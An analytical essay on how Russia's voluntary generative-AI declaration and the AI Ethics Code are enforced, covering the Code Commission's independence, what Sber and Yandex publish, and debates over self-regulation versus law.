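This is a better argument against relying on labels than against having them. Plenty of misleading pictures come from people who are joking or selling something, and automatic labelling would mark many of those pictures with little effort. The declaration assigned this labelling to developers in 2024. For large foundation models, the Communist deputies' bill would mostly remove the developer's freedom not to label.

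## What holds signatories to the declaration

The declaration itself does almost nothing to hold signatories to it. To join, an organisation fills in a form with the details of an authorised representative and of the person signing, then emails the signed copy to AI Alliance Russia. The Alliance's joining page doesn't mention any check on whether the applicant already follows the recommendations or plans to.

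In the Russian text that AI Alliance Russia published, the four general clauses come under the heading "About the declaration and its implementation", but none of them deals with implementation. The text sets no deadline for new signatories to put their terms of use or complaint form online. Signatories don't have to report on their compliance, and no auditor checks it. Users have no other body to turn to if a signatory doesn't resolve their complaint. The text contains no sanctions and no procedure for expelling a signatory or for letting one withdraw.

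Voluntary promises often rely on publicity. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment if a journalist notices, but the journalist has to know who made the promise, and the text of the Alliance's page doesn't name the signatories. Most of the recommendations are also too loose for anyone to prove a breach. The main exception is the list of things to publish online, because a reader can check whether a company has posted a link to the declaration.

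### The Code Commission and the ethics officers

The AI Ethics Code has many more implementation mechanisms than the declaration. Its English text, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), asks each signatory to appoint an AI ethics officer, preferably on joining and otherwise within two months. A signatory can also set up an internal committee for disputed questions, and AI Alliance Russia has published model rules for such committees. Following the Code also brings a modest incentive, as it "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support.

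Under draft model rules from AI Alliance Russia, the ethics officer is an employee of the signatory who trains colleagues, monitors AI systems from design to operation, runs a channel for reports of breaches, and reports to management at least once a year. The officer may also tell the Code Commission about a likely breach by the employer. A note beside this rule calls it desirable for the employment contract to protect officers who do so, which leaves the protection up to the employer. Officers can ask other departments for information, but not for commercial secrets, which at an AI company could easily include the test results for an unreleased model.

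The officers elect the Commission and its chairman for two-year terms. The Commission's rules, which AI Alliance Russia published in a second edition dated May 2022, require it to meet at least once a quarter and let it request information from signatories. It also prepares a yearly report for a supervisory board on how signatories are carrying out the Code, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the report. If a signatory breaks the Code, the Commission can propose that the board exclude that signatory. If an ethics officer repeatedly withholds information without good reason, the Alliance, which acts as the Commission's secretariat, may ask the signatory to replace the officer.

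The Code therefore has a sanction, but there is little sign that the Commission uses it. In April 2026, the Code's web page, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, listed dozens of past events, including signing ceremonies, awards and new recommendations, but no exclusions or findings of a breach. The Commission may have handled some cases privately, but an expulsion wouldn't deter other signatories if they never heard about it.

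Checking many signatories would also be difficult. The Code had 1,294 of them by then, and the working group that assesses compliance had six listed members, all with other jobs, so each would have more than 200 organisations to check.

The Commission's independence is a bigger problem. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. The other 22 listed members include Alexander Kraynov of Yandex, Lyudmila Bokova of MTS, and staff from HSE University and ITMO University. The rules require members to vote on every agenda item, with no exception for cases about their own employers, and the chairman approves each decision.

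At the end of 2025, Sber issued its first loan to a corporate client with no bank employee involved from application to decision, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), a report of an interview with a senior Sberbank executive. The Code recommends comprehensive human supervision of every AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. Sber may well be able to show that it supervises such loans properly, but if someone complained, a Sberbank manager would have to vote on the complaint and then approve the result.

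The Alliance has also set up an advisory council with members from outside the industry. AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* lists among them Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Russian Orthodox Church's commission on bioethics. Neznamov and at least two other members of the Commission also sit on the council.

### Whether the Code's machinery covers the declaration

The Code's ethics officers and Commission arguably cover the declaration too. The declaration's third clause presents it as a development of the Code, and the Code allows for more specific documents. Global Digital Forum lists the declaration among the documents based on the Code, alongside its account of the officers and the Commission.

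The Commission's rules suggest that it does not oversee compliance with the declaration. It can discuss AI in general and propose ways to regulate it, but its powers over signatories all concern the Code. The rules also predate the declaration by almost two years, and the declaration never mentions the Commission or ethics officers. By April 2026 the Commission had seven working groups, including four for medicine, education, justice and journalism, but none for generative AI. The declaration's joining form asks for an authorised representative, but the text gives that person no duties.

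The Commission can still act on signatories' conduct indirectly, because nearly all known signatories also signed the Code. Suppose a signatory runs a chatbot that advises people on their welfare benefits and lets them believe they are talking to an employee. The Commission could take this up, because the Code encourages developers to tell users about AI when it affects their rights or critical areas of their lives. If the same company put hidden labels on its pictures but never published a tool for checking them, the Commission would have no clear basis for acting, because the declaration calls for such a tool but the Code does not.

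Members of the public can also write to the Commission about unethical uses of AI through a form on the Code's page, where they are promised a reply. The mother whose child got the wrong dose of paracetamol from a homework chatbot could use this form, which is more than the declaration offers her. But the Commission couldn't order the firm to correct the chatbot, and it could propose excluding the firm only if the firm had signed the Code.

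The Alliance could close this gap without rewriting the declaration, because the fourth clause allows supplements. It could add a short supplement asking signatories to answer the Commission's questions about the declaration as well as the Code. The Alliance has already considered oversight in its draft education annex to the Code, published in November 2025, which calls for a procedure to assess whether AI systems in education are useful, effective and ethically acceptable.

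### What the companies publish

Outsiders can't see how Sber tests GigaChat, but they can look for the five items the declaration asks developers to publish, which are listed in the table below.

The most complete relevant document is Sberbank's user agreement for Smart Search, a service that uses GigaChat to generate answers and that Sberbank's partners can build into their own sites. Anyone who accepts the agreement also accepts GigaChat's separate terms and Sberbank's policy on acceptable uses of AI. Sber's developer page, *GigaChat API*, gives an email address for problems with the API.

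| Item | Sber's GigaChat | Yandex's Alice AI | An MTS generative service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Smart Search agreement, with links to GigaChat's own terms (undated, online in April 2026) | Not found | Not found |
| Link to the declaration | None in the Smart Search agreement (undated, online in April 2026); not found elsewhere | Not found | Not found |
| Contact for bad output | Address for API problems in general (undated, online in March 2026) | Not found | Not found |
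| Position on rights | Smart Search agreement gives them to the user (undated, online in April 2026) | Not found | Not found |
| Tool for checking hidden labels | Not found | Not found | Not found |

"Not found" doesn't mean a company failed to publish something. Yandex publishes terms of use for SourceCraft, a programming service with an AI assistant, so it very probably has terms for Alice AI too. A developer that doesn't use hidden labels commits no breach by lacking a checking tool. Even the missing link in the Smart Search agreement proves little, since the declaration lets a developer put the link anywhere online.

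The Smart Search agreement explicitly gives users the rights to what they generate but forbids them to use the service for commercial purposes. A designer would own a logo made with it, but would break the agreement by making the logo for a client. The declaration calls for developers to state limits of this kind.

The agreement is much less helpful on mistakes. Sberbank provides the service "as is" and takes no responsibility for the accuracy of its answers. Users may not make claims against the bank over unreliable, incorrect or insufficient information. The declaration, whose Russian word for "incorrect" has the same root, asks users to report such information to the developer. A report isn't a legal claim, so the two texts don't strictly conflict, but the agreement gives no address for reports. It also makes users responsible for privacy, which the declaration leaves out, by forbidding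 them to enter any personal data, including health information.

Yandex goes further than the declaration on security. It pays outside hackers to find weaknesses in its generative models, though an internal team would meet the declaration's terms. According to Yandex's 2025 announcement, the programme doesn't accept reports of inaccurate answers or incorrect images. That is normal for a security programme, but it means people need another way to report these errors. The store listing for Yandex's Alice AI app describes models that write text, create pictures and analyse images, so there could be many kinds of error to report.

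### HSE University's own declaration

HSE University, one of the signatories, adopted its own rules soon after the national declaration. Its Academic Council approved a declaration of ethical principles for creating and using AI on 26 June 2024, www1.ru reported. Students must disclose which research projects they used neural networks in, and must do their academic work independently, with AI as a source of information. People may enter confidential information into a neural network only with permission. The university reserves the right to ban the use or development of neural networks if they harm its work.

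These rules fit the national declaration's advice to users, which warns against using AI for essays and exams and asks people to explain the limits that apply in their organisation. But this doesn't mean one led to the other. The university described many stages of discussion, some possibly before March 2024, and every university had to decide what to do about chatbots anyway.

HSE's document is also easier to enforce than the national one, because a university already has authority over its students and staff. HSE can mark their work, question them about it and discipline them, so it doesn't need a new system to enforce a rule on disclosure. The Alliance has no comparable authority over Sber or Yandex, which helped found it.

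### The arguments over self-regulation

Vladimir Vasilyev, ITMO University's rector, argued that recommendations can prevent mistakes and so help avoid bans later. He also told ITMO's news service that regulators, big technology companies and universities had to work together, which would let them evaluate AI's progress jointly. His argument for recommendations is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly. The Alliance can add a supplement to the declaration in weeks, while the labelling rules in the 2026 AI law changed repeatedly before the Duma passed them.

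Neznamov and two Sberbank colleagues argue more broadly for combining law, ethics and technical standards, which they think can protect the public while still supporting innovation. On this view, the declaration doesn't need its own penalties because other rules can supply them. The three also describe Intellimetrics, a voluntary certification system meant to test AI against national standards. If its tests suit chatbots, a signatory could use it to get the outside check that the declaration lacks.

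Support for going slowly on legislation also comes from outside the companies. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, considers it premature to write principles for AI into law while the technology is growing so fast. But her argument is about when to legislate, so it doesn't show that companies keep promises that nobody checks.

Independent criticism of the declaration is hard to find, perhaps because so few people have noticed it. The main argument against relying on it is that the companies that helped write the recommendations also judge whether they have followed them. They will probably follow recommendations that take little money or effort, but they have a reason to decide that a recommendation doesn't apply if it would drive away customers, as visible labels might. Firms that want to cut corners can also decline to sign.

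Neznamov and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The share may have fallen because Russia had regulated AI lightly, which would be a reason to keep doing so. But the survey also suggests that a modest duty to publish information would not hold most developers back.

Russia already imposes a legal duty of disclosure on a related technology. Neznamov and colleagues explain that a 2023 law requires sites that use recommender systems, which choose the posts or products to show each person, to say that they use them, publish a document about the technology and give an email address for legal correspondence. These requirements are close to the declaration's list of things to publish, but they are compulsory. Passing a law doesn't guarantee enforcement, but a legal duty also applies to companies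 that would never sign a declaration.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether anyone knows enough yet to write good rules for AI. That matters a lot for a rule on how to test a chatbot, because a bad rule could force companies to run useless tests for years, but much less for a duty to disclose which tests a company ran.

### What public reports would add

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which came out of its Hiroshima process in 2023. Like the declaration, the code relies on companies' willingness to follow it. Unlike under the declaration, companies can publish reports on what they have done through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

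A company writes its own report, so it can leave out embarrassing facts or make weak tests sound impressive. But it has to put specific statements on the record, which others can compare with its products and earlier reports. If a company reports that it labels every generated image, a journalist can generate ten images and check for labels.

One page a year from each signatory would be enough for the declaration. It could state which tests the company ran before launching a service, how many reports of incorrect information it received, what it changed as a result, and whether it uses hidden labels. If the page also linked to the company's terms of use, its complaint form and any tool for checking labels, outsiders could fill most of the gaps in the table. There are only about ten signatories, so the Alliance could collect and publish the pages with very little work.
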